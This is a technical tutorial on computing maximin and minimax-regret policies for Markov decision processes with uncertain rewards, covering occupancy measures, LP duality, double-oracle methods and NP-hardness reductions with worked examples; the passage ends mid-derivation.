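# Computing maximin and minimax-regret policies when the reward function is uncertain

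## Uncertain rewards and the two worst-case rules

In planning under reward uncertainty, an agent knows what its actions will do but not exactly how much the results are worth. The agent might be a robot, a program that shares out computing capacity among servers, or a health authority choosing between treatments. Somebody has to put numbers on the outcomes, and Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why this is hard: most people find it extremely difficult to turn preferences into precise quantities, a full specification needs a number for every action in every situation, and it is easy to confuse the value of a situation in itself with the value of the situations it leads to.

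An agent with credible probabilities for the possible reward functions can maximise its expected value. Two other rules need no probabilities and guard against the worst case. Maximin picks the policy with the highest value under the reward function least favourable to it. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best available policy is smallest. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. When linear inequalities describe what the agent knows about its rewards, finding a maximin policy takes polynomial time, while finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

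### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has finite sets of states and actions. The agent starts in state s with probability p₀(s). At each step it sees the current state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s,a,s′), which depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property).

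The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

A policy π gives the probability π(s,a) of taking each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards an agent collects by following it. Policies could also depend on the whole history of states and actions, but this adds nothing for the problems here, for a reason that follows from the next definition.

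### Occupancy measures

Averaging the action probabilities of two optimal policies can produce a policy with a lower value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), gives an example. An agent starts at a point where it can go left into one room or right into another. In the left room, going left leads to a goal and going right leads to a dead end. In the right room, going right leads to the goal and going left leads to the dead end. The goal gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and everything else gives 0. "Always left" and "always right" both reach the goal for certain. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability in every state, and this policy ends in the dead end half the time.

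The remedy is to describe a policy by where it leads the agent. The occupancy measure f of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state:

f(s,a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Older papers, Regan and Boutilier's among them, speak of visitation frequencies. For "always left" with γ = 0.9, the entry for the starting point is 1, the entry for the left room is 0.9, and the entries for the goal sum to 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Since each visit to a pair (s,a) pays r(s,a), the value of the policy is the sum over all pairs of reward times discounted visits. This is the dot product

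value = r·f,

which here comes to 1 × 8.1 = 8.1. For a fixed f it is linear in r, and for a fixed r it is linear in f.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The time the agent spends in a state has to come from somewhere, either because it started there or because it arrived from another state one step earlier, at the cost of one more factor γ. That gives one linear equation for each state s′:

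Σ f(s′,a) over all a = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ P(s,a,s′) f(s,a) over all s and a.

In the example, the goal has p₀ = 0 and receives flow from the left room and from itself, so its flow is 0.9 × (0.9 + 8.1) = 8.1. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, read these equations as conservation of "policy flow", meaning that the flow leaving a state equals what begins there plus what enters. Adding the equations over all states shows that the entries of f always sum to 1/(1 − γ), so some authors multiply f by 1 − γ to make it sum to 1.

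The flow equations together with f ≥ 0 describe a polytope, meaning a bounded region that finitely many linear inequalities cut out of space (an equation counts as two inequalities). Call it F. Its corners, or vertices, are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Every point of F belongs to some policy, and to recover one we divide:

π(s,a) = f(s,a) / Σ f(s,b), with the sum running over all actions b.

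If the denominator is 0 for a state, the agent never visits that state, and the policy can choose any action there. Grand-Clément shows that history-dependent policies produce the same set F, so an agent that plans for a discounted sum of rewards can do just as well with policies that depend only on the current state.

Averaging works with occupancy measures. The midpoint between those of "always left" and "always right" assigns 0.5 to each action at the starting point, 0.45 to going left in the left room and 0.45 to going right in the right room. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a policy that tosses a coin at the start, then goes left in the left room and right in the right room. Its value is 8.1, compared with 4.05 for the policy that tosses a coin everywhere.

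### The reward polytope

Suppose now that the agent knows p₀, P and γ but not r. What it knows about r takes the form of a finite list of linear inequalities, written

Cr ≤ d,

where each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of d, is one inequality. The set of all reward functions that satisfy the list is the reward polytope, here called R. Regan and Boutilier assume that it is bounded, since otherwise the worst case could be infinitely bad.

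The inequalities can come from a designer's knowledge or from a user's answers to questions. A designer who knows that an action is worth between 0 and 10 can write this as two inequalities. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries of the form "Is r(s,a) ≥ b?", where either answer narrows the interval for that reward. They suggest rephrasing the query as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so that the user does not have to think in numbers.

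Demonstrated behaviour can also constrain the reward function. If a demonstrator acts optimally, no other policy does better under the true reward function, which gives one linear constraint on r for each rival policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the idea to imperfect demonstrators. For each one they take a declared bound ε on how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum and require r·(g − h) ≤ ε for every g in F, where h is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This amounts to one inequality for each corner of F, and there may be an enormous number of corners. A standard linear programming argument replaces them with a short list of inequalities by adding one auxiliary unknown per state. Each new demonstration adds constraints, so the set of candidate reward functions can shrink but never grow. If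 a declared ε is too small, the constraints can exclude the true reward function.

### The two rules as formulas

With F for the available policies and R for the candidate reward functions, the maximin rule solves

max over f in F of [ min over r in R of r·f ].

A maximin policy is one whose lowest value across the candidate reward functions is as high as possible.

Regret needs a comparison. The regret of f under r is the value of the best policy for r minus the value of f, that is, the maximum of r·(g − f) over all g in F. The max regret of f is its largest regret over all candidates r, and the minimax-regret rule solves

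min over f in F of [ max over r in R and g in F of r·(g − f) ].

Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game in which the agent commits to f and an adversary replies with a reward function r and the best policy g for it. They call the adversary's reply a witness because it shows how large the regret of f can be. If the max regret of f is δ, then whatever the true reward function is, no other policy would have done better than f by more than δ. A maximin policy instead guarantees a minimum value, without guaranteeing any limit on regret.

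The two rules agree when the best achievable value is the same under every candidate r, since regret is then that best value minus the value of f. Usually the best value varies with r, and the rules can differ greatly. For example, all policies are equally good under a constant reward function, so it creates no regret and does not affect the minimax-regret choice. But if R contains the function that is 0 everywhere, and no function in R is ever negative, then every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and maximin cannot choose among them.

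Both rules come from statistics. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the choice that minimises the largest possible loss, which is equivalent to maximin if loss is the negative of reward. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) reports that Leonard Savage suggested the regret version in 1951, in a review of Wald's 1950 book. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic". Regan and Boutilier, citing Savage's later book *The Foundations of Statistics*, say that he suggested minimax regret, "though not endorsed".

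### A safe action and a risky one

Take the smallest possible case: one decision, two actions. The safe action pays 1. The risky action pays an unknown amount x between 0 and 10. As an MDP this has a single state and γ = 0, so an occupancy measure is just a pair of probabilities, and the reward polytope is the segment of points (1, x) with 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. Let p be the probability of the risky action. The value of the policy is

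(1 − p) + px.

For maximin, the worst case is x = 0 for every p, which gives a value of 1 − p. This is highest at p = 0, so the maximin policy always takes the safe action and has a worst-case value of 1. Its maximum regret is 10 − 1 = 9, which occurs when x = 10.

If x is below 1, the safe action is best and the regret is 1 − (1 − p) − px = p(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0, where it equals p. If x is above 1, the risky action is best and the regret is x − (1 − p) − px = (1 − p)(x − 1), which is largest at x = 10, where it equals 9(1 − p). The max regret is the larger of p and 9(1 − p). The first rises with p and the second falls, so the max regret is smallest where they are equal. Solving p = 9(1 − p) gives p = 0.9, so the minimax-regret policy takes the risky action with probability 0.9. Its max regret is 0.9, and its worst-case value is 0.1, at x = 0.

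| Policy | Value if x = 0 | Value if x = 10 | Worst value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe (maximin) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Always risky | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky with probability 0.9 (minimax regret) | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Manski gives a general formula for a planner who can split a population between two treatments and knows only a lower and an upper bound for each. With bounds of 1 and 1 for the first treatment and 0 and 10 for the second, the formula assigns (10 − 1)/[(10 − 1) + (1 − 0)] = 9/10 of the population to the second, which matches the minimax-regret split.

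The minimax-regret policy depends heavily on the upper bound of 10. If the bound is instead some U greater than 1, the same steps give p = (U − 1)/U, so the agent takes the risky action half the time when U = 2 and 99% of the time when U = 100. The maximin choice does not change with U. How reassuring this is probably depends on how much one trusts the person who supplied U.

The formulas also assume that the agent does not see its rewards while it acts. Grand-Clément stresses this point for maximin and shows that, for a reward polytope, seeing them would not raise the best worst-case value. Under minimax regret, however, seeing rewards can help a great deal. If the safe/risky choice repeats forever with γ = 0.9, every number in the table grows tenfold, so the lowest max regret is 9. An agent that could see its rewards would try the risky action once, learn x, and choose correctly from then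 on, so its regret would be at most 1.

### What "easy" and "hard" mean

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work of solving it grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. An algorithm that takes exponential time may need twice as many steps each time the input grows by one item.

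The input for an MDP with uncertain rewards consists of the transition probabilities, the starting probabilities, the discount factor and the inequalities Cr ≤ d. Its length depends on the number of states, actions and inequalities, and on how many digits each number has. Littman and colleagues measure input size the same way for MDPs with known rewards, and report that linear programming solves those MDPs in polynomial time.

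Counting policies or corners instead would hide the difficulty. An MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, deterministic policies. If each of its 50 rewards has a lower and an upper bound, the reward polytope has 100 inequalities and 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. A computer examining a billion corners a second would take about 13 days to check them all, and more than 36 years if the MDP had ten more state-action pairs.

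Some questions are hard to answer but have answers that are easy to check. Finding a group of 20 people in a network who all know each other may take a very long search, but checking the 190 pairs in a proposed group is quick. The list of 20 names is called a certificate. Similarly, x = 10 is a certificate that the max regret of the safe action is at least 9. A single candidate reward function can't show that the max regret is at most 9, because that claim covers all of them.

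A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though this is unproven. NP-hardness describes the worst inputs of each size, so many inputs may still be easy.

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows that a fast method for it would also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Grand-Clément uses the problem of finding the size k of the largest group in a network who all know each other. From any network he builds an MDP with uncertain rewards and transitions in which the lowest possible value of a fixed policy is −1 + 1/k, so anyone who could compute that value quickly could also find k quickly. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*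 (2026) contains a similar proof for regret. There the policy sets each variable of a logical formula to true or false, each clause becomes a scenario with its own transition probabilities, and the max regret can be 0 only if some assignment makes every clause true. Both proofs rely on uncertain transitions, so neither covers the case where only the rewards are uncertain.

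## Why the maximin policy is a linear program

The maximin rule puts a minimum inside a maximum, while a linear program (LP) allows only one linear objective and finitely many linear constraints. We can remove the inner minimum by maximising a number t, the guaranteed value, subject to t ≤ r·f for every r in the reward polytope R. One constraint per corner is enough, because a linear function over a polytope is always lowest at some corner. Grand-Clément uses this form when the candidates are a finite list of K reward functions, because it then adds only K constraints. When inequalities define R, the number of corners can be enormous (2⁵⁰ in the 10-state example), but linear programming duality makes it unnecessary to list them.

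### From a minimum to a maximum

Hold the occupancy measure f fixed. Finding its worst reward function means minimising r·f subject to Cr ≤ d. Since f is now just a list of constants, this is an LP in r. Suppose somebody supplies a non-negative number yᵢ for each inequality in Cr ≤ d, chosen so that

Cᵀy = −f.

Multiply each inequality by its yᵢ and add up the results. The left side is y·Cr = (Cᵀy)·r = −r·f, and the right side is d·y. So

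r·f ≥ −d·y for every r in R.

Each such y gives a single lower bound on the value of f that holds for all candidate reward functions. The largest of these bounds is the optimal value of the dual problem, which is to maximise −d·y subject to Cᵀy = −f and y ≥ 0. By linear programming duality, this bound equals the minimum of r·f over R, provided that R is non-empty and bounded.

The agent's choice of f was already a maximisation, and the choice of y is now one too, so a single problem can cover both:

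maximise −d·y over f and y, subject to

- the flow equations for f, one for each state
- the linking equations: Cᵀy + f = 0
- the sign constraints: f ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The original problem multiplied two lists of unknowns, r and f. The new one does not contain r, and every unknown appears only with a constant coefficient.

With n states, k actions and m inequalities, the LP has nk + m unknowns and n + nk equations. For 10 states, 5 actions and a lower and an upper bound on each reward, that is 150 unknowns and 60 equations. The coefficients come straight from the input, so they have no more digits than the input numbers. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs therefore find a maximin policy in polynomial time.

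The derivation requires the value to be linear in the uncertain quantity and the available occupancy measures to form a polytope. It fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the value is not linear in them. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that even evaluating one fixed policy is then NP-hard in general. The derivation also fails when policies must be deterministic, because only the corners of F are then available.

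### The safe and risky actions again

In the earlier example the safe action pays 1 and the risky one pays x, between 0 and 10. As inequalities of the form Cr ≤ d, these facts are

r(safe) ≤ 1, −r(safe) ≤ −1, r(risky) ≤ 10, −r(risky) ≤ 0.

Call the four multipliers y₁ to y₄, and let p again be the probability of the risky action. The only flow equation requires the two entries of f to sum to 1, so they are 1 − p and p. The linking equations become

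y₂ − y₁ = 1 − p and y₄ − y₃ = p,

and the objective −d·y is y₂ − y₁ − 10y₃, or 1 − p − 10y₃. The best choice is y₃ = 0 and p = 0, which gives a guaranteed value of 1. The agent always takes the safe action, as before. The multiplier y₃ belongs to the upper bound of 10, and its being 0 explains why the maximin choice did not change when that bound did.

### A certificate for the guaranteed value

The vector y proves that a policy is worth at least t under every candidate reward function, even though there are infinitely many of them. Someone who receives f and y can check this without solving an optimisation problem or trusting the software that produced them. They check that f satisfies the flow equations, that f and y have no negative entries, and that Cᵀy = −f, then compute −d·y to get the guaranteed value. In the 10-state case, this means checking 60 equations and 150 signs.

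Any policy has such a certificate, whether or not it is a maximin policy. The minimax-regret policy of the example takes the risky action with probability 0.9. Its certificate is y = (0, 0.1, 0, 0.9), for which −d·y = 0.1. This multiplies the lower bound of 1 on the safe action's reward by 0.1 and the lower bound of 0 on the risky action's reward by 0.9, so the policy is worth at least 0.1.

A single reward function is enough for a second certificate, which proves that no other policy guarantees more. If the best achievable value under some r in R is t, no policy can guarantee more than t. In the example, x = 0 gives such a certificate, because no policy earns more than 1 there.

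### The order of the two moves

It is not obvious that a reward function good enough for this second certificate always exists. It does, and the reason is again duality. The dual of the combined LP has as its unknowns a reward function r and a number v(s) for each state:

minimise Σ p₀(s)v(s), subject to Cr ≤ d and v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s,a,s′)v(s′) for all s and a.

For a fixed r, this is the standard LP for the best value that any policy can achieve under r. Minimising over r as well finds the candidate under which even the best policy does worst. The two LPs have the same optimal value, so

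max over f of min over r of r·f = min over r of max over f of r·f.

If an adversary picks r to hurt the agent, an agent that must commit first therefore does as well as one that learns r before choosing. An optimal f and an optimal r form a saddle point, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Grand-Clément proves the equality for any set of reward functions that is convex (it contains every average of its members) and compact (closed and bounded). Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) also prove it in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*.

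A maximin policy can depend on the current state alone, but it may have to randomise. In Grand-Clément's example there is one state with two actions, and the reward function is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its worst-case value is min{x, 1 − x}/(1 − γ). This is largest at x = 1/2, which guarantees a value of 5 when γ = 0.9. Both deterministic policies guarantee only 0.

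In the same example, knowing the saddle-point reward function is not enough to find the maximin policy. If R also contains every average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the saddle-point reward function is (1/2, 1/2), which gives the agent's best policy the lowest value. Every policy is optimal under it, including the two that guarantee nothing, so a planner has to solve for f directly.

### Non-convex sets

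If the only candidates are the reward functions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the set is not convex and the order of moves matters. An agent that learns the reward function first gets 10 by always taking the rewarded action, while one that commits first can guarantee only 5. Adding the weighted averages of the two candidates makes the set convex but does not change the maximin policy, because r·f is linear in r and so its minimum stays the same.

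An agent that sees its rewards can do better than that policy. It can choose its first action at random, infer the reward function from the first reward, and then always take the rewarded action. Grand-Clément calculates that this strategy has an expected discounted return of 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5 when γ = 0.9. The strategy would fail if (1/2, 1/2) were also a candidate, because both actions would then give the same reward and seeing it would not help the agent.

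### Different starting states

In an ordinary MDP one policy can be optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément shows that maximin policies need not have this property. His example has two states and γ = 0, so only the first action counts, and one unknown number t between 0 and 1 fixes all the rewards:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| State s₀ | 1 − t | −1 |
| State s₁ | 0 | 2t − 1 |

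An agent that always starts in s₁ should take the first action, because the second could yield −1. If it instead starts in either state with probability 1/2, it should take the first action in s₀, which gives a high reward when t is low. The second action in s₁ then becomes a useful hedge, because it gives a high reward when t is high. The best plan is to toss a coin in s₁, which has a worst-case value of 1/4, compared with 0 for always taking the first action. A planner that solved the problem again on finding itself in s₁ would take the first action instead of tossing the coin.

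Robust planning software usually works out the worst case one state at a time. Gadot and colleagues show that for coupled rewards, this recursion solves the problem for a larger set, the smallest one that contains R and lets the rewards at each state vary independently of those at other states. In the two-state example, the adversary could then set t = 1 in s₀ and t = 0 in s₁, and the best guaranteed value would drop from 1/4 to 0. The combined LP avoids this because it requires the rewards at all states to come from the same reward function in R.

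### Independent intervals

If each reward r(s,a) has its own lower bound l(s,a) and upper bound, and no constraint links different rewards, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. Occupancy measures are never negative, so the worst case for any policy sets every reward to its lower bound. The maximin policy is therefore an optimal policy for l, and a deterministic one always exists. In the LP, the multipliers of the upper bounds are 0 and those of the lower bounds equal f. The safe/risky problem was an example.

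Gadot and colleagues also study coupled rewards, where the candidates lie within distance α of a nominal reward function r₀. The worst-case value is then r₀·f minus a penalty that depends on how distance is measured. If every reward can be off by up to α independently, the penalty is α/(1 − γ) for all policies, so the maximin policy is just an optimal policy for r₀. If instead the errors can total at most α, the penalty is α times the largest entry of f. Spreading visits across state-action pairs lowers this penalty, because the worst-case reward function puts all the error on the most visited pair. Both versions are still LPs. With Euclidean distance, the penalty is α times the length of f, and the problem is a convex program but not a linear one.

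### Very large problems: the double-oracle method

An LP of polynomial size can still be too large for a computer's memory. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) met this problem in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, where a robot had to cross a mapped room while an opponent placed hidden sensors. Each possible placement gave one cost function, and the goal was to minimise the robot's worst expected cost, which is maximin with the signs reversed.

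Stated with rewards rather than costs, their double-oracle method keeps a short list of deterministic policies and a short list of reward functions. In each round it solves the small game in which the agent can only mix policies from the first list and the adversary can only mix reward functions from the second. It then finds the best policy against the adversary's mixture, which takes only an ordinary MDP solver. The value of that policy is an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee. It also finds the worst reward function for the agent's mixture, and the mixture's value under that function is a lower bound on the best possible guarantee. The method adds both to the lists and stops when the bounds meet. It must stop because there are finitely many policies and reward functions to add, and the bounds are equal if a round adds nothing new.

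In the safe/risky problem, suppose the lists start with the risky action and x = 10. In the first round, the upper bound is 10, and the worst response to the risky action, x = 0, gives a lower bound of 0. The best response to x = 0 is the safe action, so the upper bound falls to 1 in the second round. In the third round, the agent's list includes the safe action, which guarantees 1, so the lower bound also becomes 1.

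McMahan and colleagues divided their map into grids of different sizes, with 16 directions of movement from each cell, and timed the method against a commercial solver applied directly to the full LP.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Full LP | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
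| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

The largest grid has nearly a million state-action pairs. The times come from a 1 GHz machine with 512 MB of memory, and the three slowest LP runs were slow partly because the solver was running out of memory. The double-oracle times also leave out some of the overhead of calling the solver. Even so, the double-oracle method was more than ten times faster on the smallest problems, where memory mattered less. At least 90% of its running time went into finding best policies, so a faster planner would speed it up almost in proportion.

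The robot in these experiments cannot detect the sensors. McMahan and colleagues point out that if it could, the sensors' hidden placement would make the task a partially observable MDP, a type of problem known to be hard to solve.

The method also works for a reward polytope, since a small LP over Cr ≤ d finds the worst reward function for any given f. Regan and Boutilier used a variant of it and found that maximin took significantly less time to compute than minimax regret, which they attributed to maximin needing only a pair of linear programs.

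### Polytopes without a short description, and no-regret methods

Sometimes nobody can write down all the inequalities for R. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) consider the reward functions under which an expert's policy is within ε of optimal. In one of their examples, the expert takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice, and the maximin policy takes the bottom route instead.

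To solve such problems, Huang and colleagues need only a test that, given a reward function, either accepts it or returns an inequality that it violates. The test uses an ordinary MDP solver to compute the best policy for that reward function, then checks whether this policy beats the expert by more than ε. If it does, the policy supplies the violated inequality. With this test, the ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for linear programs, finds an exact maximin policy in polynomial time. Huang and colleagues think the method needs too much computation to be practical, so they also give an iterative method whose answer after T rounds is within a constant times 1/√T of the optimum, which means that halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds.

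Methods of this second kind have both players adjust their choices over T rounds, then return the average of the agent's choices. They rely on no-regret learning, where "regret" has a different meaning from the one used so far. Here it is how far a player's total over all rounds falls short of the total from the best single choice in hindsight. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017), which names MDPs with uncertain rewards as an application, proves that the average falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T.

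The players must move in parallel, though, or the one that moves first must learn by a deterministic rule. Pokutta and Xu give a small counterexample in which one player picks at random and the other responds optimally to the actual pick. The best guaranteed value is 0, but the averaged answer never does better than −1/5, however many rounds they play. The usual regret guarantee for randomised learners does not cover an opponent who has seen the random draw. Replacing the randomised learner with a deterministic one, such as online gradient descent, restores the guarantee.

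## Why the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard to compute

Under maximin, the adversary chooses only a reward function, and its best choice against a fixed policy f is the solution of an LP. Under minimax regret, the adversary chooses a reward function r and a rival policy g together to maximise r·(g − f). Both r and g are unknown, so the adversary's problem is no longer an LP, and all of the difficulty comes from the product r·g. The agent's choice of f remains easy given a way to compute the max regret of any policy.

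### The agent's side

For a fixed reward function r and a fixed rival g, r·(g − f) is a linear function of f. The max regret of f is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two policies' occupancy measures is at most the average of its values at those two points. Every local minimum of a convex function on a polytope is also a global minimum, so a planner that keeps moving f in directions that reduce max regret will reach one.

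The witness for a policy's max regret narrows the search for a better policy. Suppose a policy f has max regret 5, with witness (r, g). Any policy f′ with lower max regret must satisfy r·g − r·f′ < 5, so it must earn more than f under r. This inequality cuts away part of F, and the ellipsoid method needs only polynomially many such cuts to find the minimum. A fast method for evaluating max regret would therefore give a fast method for finding the minimax-regret policy.

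Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, proves the convexity and uses it to build an algorithm. Each round finds the witness for the current occupancy measure, shifts the occupancy measure a little in the direction of the witness reward function, and moves back to the nearest point of F. Moving back is a convex quadratic program, which takes polynomial time, but finding the witness is hard. Regan and Boutilier's exact method alternates between choosing f against a short list of witnesses and searching for a new witness, and they attribute the long running time of each round entirely to the search.

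### The adversary's side

For a fixed r, an ordinary MDP solver finds the best rival. Write V*(r) for the value of that rival, so that the regret of f under r is

V*(r) − r·f.

V* is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of r, one for each deterministic policy, so it is convex in r. Subtracting the linear term r·f from V* gives a function that is still convex. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) divides the reward polytope into regions, each with a different optimal policy. V* is linear within each region, and its slope changes at the borders.

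The adversary has to maximise a convex function, which is harder than minimising one. In the safe/risky problem, the regret of the policy that tosses a coin is 0.5 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1, and rises to 4.5 at x = 10. An adversary that starts at x = 0.5 and moves uphill stops at x = 0, where the regret is 0.5, one ninth of the maximum.

A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so the adversary could try every corner. One unknown reward gives two corners, but the 10-state example has 2⁵⁰. The adversary could instead go through the rival policies, solving an LP to find the worst r for each fixed g. The 10-state MDP would need nearly 10 million LPs, and each extra state multiplies that number by 5. Oh and Kim point out that the rival in a witness must be a nondominated policy (one that is optimal for some candidate reward function), but there can be a great many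 of these too.

The duality argument used for maximin still works for a fixed rival g. It replaces the maximum over r with a minimum over non-negative multipliers z satisfying Cᵀz = g − f, and the agent can choose z along with f. But z depends on g, so the combined LP needs a separate list of multipliers for every rival and grows with the number of rivals. Working backwards from later states to earlier ones does not help either, because, as Regan and Boutilier observe, it would give the adversary too much power by letting it set rewards independently at each stage.

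These failures don't rule out some cleverer method. Only a proof of NP-hardness is evidence of that kind.

### Xu and Mannor's theorem

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, announced that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain. Later papers cite this result, including one by Oh and Kim and *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017). In a thesis from the same year as the announcement, Xu considered an MDP with finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and a known starting distribution, where the planner knows only that the rewards lie in a bounded polytope. Xu proved that deciding whether a given policy's max regret is at least 1 is NP-complete in the number of states, actions and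 inequalities defining the polytope. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that a computer can quickly check a yes-answer when given a suitable certificate.

The proof starts from the standard NP-hard problem of deciding, given a matrix H and a vector t, whether some vector x whose entries are all 0 or 1 satisfies Hx ≤ t. Xu builds an MDP in which the agent first chooses between an action that gives a reward of −1 for certain and one that leads to states s₁, …, sₙ. In state sᵢ the agent has two actions, with rewards −xᵢ and −(1 − xᵢ). The candidate reward functions form the polytope where every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and Hx ≤ t, so x can have fractional entries.

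The regret of the policy that accepts the certain −1 reaches 1 only if another policy gets 0. For that to happen, one of the two actions in every state sᵢ must give a reward of 0, which requires every xᵢ to be 0 or 1. The policy's max regret is therefore at least 1 if and only if the original problem has a solution, so a fast algorithm for evaluating max regret would also solve that problem quickly.

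The theorem is about computing the max regret of a given policy. Xu states that finding the minimax-regret policy is also NP-hard but gives no separate proof. That claim doesn't follow from the theorem, because the minimax-regret policy might be obvious even when its max regret is hard to compute. The construction below is an illustration, not a published proof. It starts with a case where this happens, then adds one state to make the policy itself hard to find.

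### A hard problem with an obvious best policy

Not-all-equal satisfiability is a standard NP-hard problem. Its input is a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation, and the three literals of a clause involve different variables. An assignment satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true and at least one false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause.

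Given such a formula with n variables, build an MDP with n start states, each with probability 1/n. In state i the action "plus" pays xᵢ and the action "minus" pays −xᵢ, and then the process ends. The numbers xᵢ are unknown, but each lies between −1 and 1, and for every clause

−1 ≤ (sum of the three literals) ≤ 1,

where variable i counts as xᵢ and its negation as −xᵢ. With m clauses this makes 2n + 2m inequalities, plus n equations that tie the reward of "minus" to that of "plus". Writing all this down takes little longer than writing down the formula.

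The uniform policy, which tosses a fair coin in every state, minimises max regret here. Swapping any policy's probabilities of "plus" and "minus" in every state gives a policy that performs under −x as the original does under x. Since −x is a candidate whenever x is, the two policies have the same max regret. Their average is the uniform policy, whose max regret, by convexity, is no higher than theirs. This argument requires that the agent can randomise, and Ahmed and colleagues note that minimax-regret policies do so in general.

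The uniform policy earns 0 on average for every x. The best policy for a given x picks the better action in each state and earns the average of the |xᵢ|. The minimax regret M is therefore the largest average of |xᵢ| over all candidate vectors x.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, set xᵢ = 1 for the true variables and xᵢ = −1 for the false ones. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 and not all equal add up to 1 or −1, so x meets all the clause constraints. Every |xᵢ| is 1, and M = 1.

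If no assignment satisfies the formula, any candidate x still defines an assignment in which variable i is true if xᵢ ≥ 0 and false otherwise. This assignment fails some clause, so the three literals of that clause are all non-negative or all non-positive. Their absolute values then add up to the absolute value of their sum, which is at most 1. The other n − 3 variables contribute at most 1 each, so the |xᵢ| add up to at most n − 2, and M is at most 1 − 2/n.

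So M equals 1 when the formula is satisfiable and is at most 1 − 2/n when it isn't. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing the minimax regret could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, so computing the minimax regret is NP-hard.

Maximin is trivial on the same problem. The vector x = 0 is always a candidate and gives every policy a value of 0, so no policy can guarantee more than 0, which the uniform policy achieves. Both rules can even select the same policy here, but computing that policy's maximum regret is hard.

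### Making the policy itself hard to find

To prove that the policy is hard to find, we need the unknown number M to affect what the agent should do. We add a state 0 where the process starts with probability 1/2, and let it start in each of the n old states with probability 1/(2n). We also add an unknown y between 0 and 1. In state 0, the first action gives reward y and the second gives 2(1 − y), and the process then ends. In the old constraints, we replace every 1 by y and every −1 by −y. The possible rewards in the old states now grow with y, and at y = 0 all the xᵢ must be 0.

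Let p be the probability of the first action in state 0. The swapping argument still applies to the old states, so the agent can toss a coin there without raising its max regret. Every candidate lies on a line from the point where x and y are all 0 to some candidate with y = 1, and regret is convex along that line, so the worst case is at one end or the other:

- At y = 0 the second action pays 2 and the first pays 0. The regret is ½ · 2p = p.
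- At y = 1 the first action pays 1 and the second pays 0. The regret is at most ½ · (1 − p + M), and some candidate reaches this figure.

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at

p = (1 + M)/3.

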